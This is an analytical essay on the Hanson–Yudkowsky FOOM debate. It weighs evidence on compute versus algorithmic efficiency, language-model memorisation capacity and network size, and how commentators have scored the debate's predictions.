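Suppose the first AGI takes 10^27 FLOP to train, roughly the compute of a leading run in 2026. A saving like KataGo's would reduce that to 2 × 10^25, which is as much as GPT-4 took and would still require a data centre. A saving as large as the one in chess would reduce it to 4 × 10^22, which ten H100s could do in under seven weeks. However, the chess figure is for search during a game and may not carry over to training.

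These savings came only after the first successes, though. They are a good reason to doubt that AGI will always need a data centre, but they give a small team little hope of building it first.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky has a more radical explanation for the record. In a 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, he accepted that many of the interesting results had come from using huge amounts of compute. In the review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn writes that Yudkowsky attributed this to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science", and paraphrases him as saying that everyone is too stupid to program a human-level AI on a 2008 computer.

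The reply is hard to refute because it concerns programs that nobody has written. A basic fact about computer science here would be a proved minimum amount of computation, like the one for sorting. Any program that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons on average. Nobody has proved such a minimum for general intelligence, and it is hard to see how anyone could without defining the task exactly.

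Weaker evidence could still count against him. If the dependence on compute comes from researchers' limits, then AI systems that are better at research than people should find designs that do far more on small machines. Work on nanoGPT is an early and very partial test. Human contestants made one small training run about 30 times cheaper, but two AI agents in a related contest with narrower rules saved only 2% of the training steps. This proves little, because those agents were not better researchers than people. But if much better systems worked on such problems for years and the savings levelled off far short of the brain's estimated efficiency, that would seriously weaken the reply.

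Even if Yudkowsky is right, his reply doesn't support the old forecast. He added that cognitive limitations are also facts, often stable ones, and that if AI arrives soon, the future will probably look much like the present in this respect. The researchers on a small team in a basement would have the same limitations. He can still claim that a compact AGI is possible, but he has given up most of the reason to expect people to build one first.

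1a3orn suspects a larger change of mind, because Yudkowsky has since called for international law to ban huge GPU clusters, and a ban would predictably push researchers towards better algorithms. That inference seems weak to me, because someone who thinks people are bad at finding such algorithms has a good reason to restrict the computing power they use instead.

### Does a large network mean a complex solution?

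A network holds less information than its number of parameters would lead one to expect. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the real capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training transformers on random data. Such data have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Each doubling of the probability it gives to the correct data counts as one stored bit. The total stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

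For Chinchilla, this gives:

```
capacity:       70 × 10^9 parameters × 3.6 bits   = 2.5 × 10^11 bits  (about 32 gigabytes)
training text:  1.4 × 10^12 tokens × 2.85 bits    = 4.0 × 10^12 bits  (about 500 gigabytes)
```

The 2.85 bits are Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 nats per token, converted to bits. They measure the part of each token that the model can't predict. Even using everything the model has learned about language, storing the exact wording of its training text would take 16 times its capacity, so it can't simply have memorised the text. Morris and colleagues observed the same limit in their experiments, where models memorised until they reached capacity, then memorised less of the particular texts as they began to generalise.

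Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found about 2 bits per parameter after training a model on each of a set of made-up facts 1,000 times. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks together. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorise random labels. The figure seems to depend on the task and the training, but in all these experiments capacity grew roughly in line with the number of parameters. Knowledge of the world can take up much of that capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

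But capacity is only an upper limit on what a network has learned. Some researchers argue that larger networks find simpler solutions, because they can represent more candidates and training seems to favour the simple ones. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin of MIT found that small image-recognition networks often contained a subnetwork, less than a fifth of their size, that could match their accuracy when trained alone from the same starting values. On this view, extra parameters mostly help by making a network more likely to contain a good small one. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University makes the related argument that larger networks can be easier to compress than smaller ones. If this is right, a network's size reflects how hard people had to search for a solution and is a poor measure of how complex that solution is.

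Language models fit the argument badly. Researchers can't usually delete most of a well-trained language model's parameters without making it noticeably worse. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each parameter in 8 bits didn't reduce capacity, but that storing it in 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. A plausible reason is that text always has more details to learn. Once a network has found a compact way to add numbers, it can use its spare parameters to store the dates of battles, and its loss will fall a little further.

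Both sides may be right about different kinds of knowledge. Grammar is highly regular, and in 2023 TinyStories showed that models with under 10 million parameters could write coherent children's stories. History and medicine contain far more separate facts. Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Even if it would, it could not learn from such videos when the Thirty Years' War ended.

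A large network could therefore reason in a simple way, and much of its size may reflect how much there is to know. Using that knowledge needn't take much compute. In *Physics of Language Models*, mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet their knowledge capacity fell by a factor of 1.3.

### How readers scored the debate

In 2023, 1a3orn scored the predictions in Hanson and Yudkowsky's published debate for which evidence was available. The test was whose view would have left a reader less surprised by the fifteen years after the debate.

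| Disputed claim | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky was right |
| AI will arrive before emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson was right to disagree |
| Improving one AI project won't help others much | Hanson was right to disagree |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson was right to disagree |
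| Human knowledge matters little with the right architecture | Too unclear to call |
| A few insights are enough | Hanson on the work required, Yudkowsky if it means a simple design |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall. That conclusion depends heavily on the verdict on compute, which is right about the trend, since the compute used in large training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. But 1a3orn's summary that algorithms without huge compute had achieved "approximately nothing" is too strong. AlexNet ran on two gaming cards, and the chess tests suggest that combining better programs with faster machines yields more than the sum of their separate gains.

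Readers disputed some of the scores. Two commenters thought Yudkowsky had won on the exchange of learned content. One argued that two language models can learn from each other only by training on each other's outputs, and the other that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. Later practice favours Hanson, since Stockfish learns from positions that Leela Chess Zero has scored, and Nvidia built a speech recogniser by attaching a speech network to an existing language model. Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky would win if a model with 13 billion parameters matched a predecessor ten times its size while using a tenth of its training compute. That would show that design matters, but whoever finds such a method can also use it with a larger compute budget, and the leading laboratories generally have.

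Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* that most of the questions could wait. But he gave Yudkowsky an obvious advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson an obvious advantage on compute, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. His assessment is probably the fairest short summary of the debate, and events since 2023 have strengthened both Yudkowsky's points and Hanson's.

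Yudkowsky scores himself much higher. He had said in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero went further than he expected, and in 2021 he told Ngo that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". He said GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than he had argued for against Hanson. He recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no cortex for designing cars, but 1a3orn searched the debate for "car" and "cortex" and didn't find the argument. Whether or not he made it, reality went further than his position only on simplicity and generality, and it went at least as far in the other direction on compute and stored knowledge.

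For this reason, some readers think deep learning contradicted both men. Yudkowsky expected a well-understood design that would learn efficiently from little data. Hanson expected many specialised modules, which people and companies would build up over a long time. Deep learning instead produced one general design that nobody fully understands, which used enormous compute to learn a vast amount of content from raw text. I find it hard to see either man's 2008 view in that, although each can point to a part that fits.

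Others changed their minds over narrower evidence. In a 2020 comment on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had an off-the-shelf architecture and improved mainly by getting bigger. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. That is a long lead for a software product, but far shorter than the lead in the basement scenario, and it came from spending more on compute.

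Peter McCluskey moved towards Hanson's view in 2017 because of a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. According to McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests and beat them only at social learning. McCluskey asked why a much better general learning algorithm would be so hard to see at that age if it explained human success. One answer is that human brains take far longer to mature, which weakens the comparison.

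By 2025 Yudkowsky was describing a very different kind of AI from the one he had once hoped to design. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, write that modern AI is grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the parameters, but not the mind that results. Such a system amounts to a short program with a great deal of learned content. Yet *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, finds that roughly the first two-thirds of the book retell the story that Yudkowsky's circle told between 2005 and 2008. He evidently kept his case for danger when the kind of AI changed, so that case depended less on compactness than the old debate suggests.

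Byrnes remains closer to the original position, though he reports in *Foom & Doom 1* that most safety researchers place the old scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". Calling it extraordinarily unlikely is defensible if AGI comes from present methods, but "already falsified" goes too far, because a record of what people have tried can't falsify a claim about a design they haven't found.

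### Hanson's test and language models

In 2017 Hanson agreed that if AI systems kept getting more capable over many years without getting more complex, that would favour Yudkowsky's view. Language models are now broad enough to be tested this way.

That has more or less happened if we judge by architecture. The core of a modern language model is still a stack of similar layers, and a tiny version of it fits in 200 lines of Python. Developers have added mixture of experts and reinforcement learning, but these additions are small compared with the growth in ability. The learned content, however, has become far more complex. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had a year earlier.

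Building large language models looks more like Hanson's description of ordinary software. 1a3orn cites OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. Google's PaLM 2 report credited 18 people with work on the data, fewer with work on the architecture, and more with work on the infrastructure. So the evidence fits Yudkowsky's view better on the models' design, but it fits Hanson's better on what the models contain and how people produce it.

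Hanson added a second test in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general, and that innovation in most fields comes in small steps. His evidence for small steps was that the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations, and that locomotive speeds rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He admitted that AlphaGo was a "lump", but said it was no larger than others in the past seventy years of computing. He said his view could change if he saw examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

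The transformer is a reasonable candidate for such an innovation. But its full value appeared only as compute grew, and by then every major laboratory was using it. Hanson could accept that the transformer was a large lump of insight and still deny that it gave any one project a decisive lead, which was the part of the argument he cared about most.

Hanson (2023) restated his position in *AI risk, again* a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and language models had changed it little. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes his forecast that the world economy will probably enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries", after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He has also argued that very large technical advances, techniques that improve abilities across the board, and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long are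 each rare, and that a technique with all three properties would be rarer still.

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an article from the period of GPT-3, Hanson even guessed that emulations were a bit more likely than language models to reach human-level intelligence first. An emulation is a detailed scan of a particular brain, running on a computer. It is about as far from a compact design as a mind could be, because it copies everything the person has learned without anyone needing to understand how it works. His guess looks much worse now, because language models have advanced a great deal and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson was right that a capable AI would need vast mental content, but he greatly underestimated how quickly a general method could get it from text.
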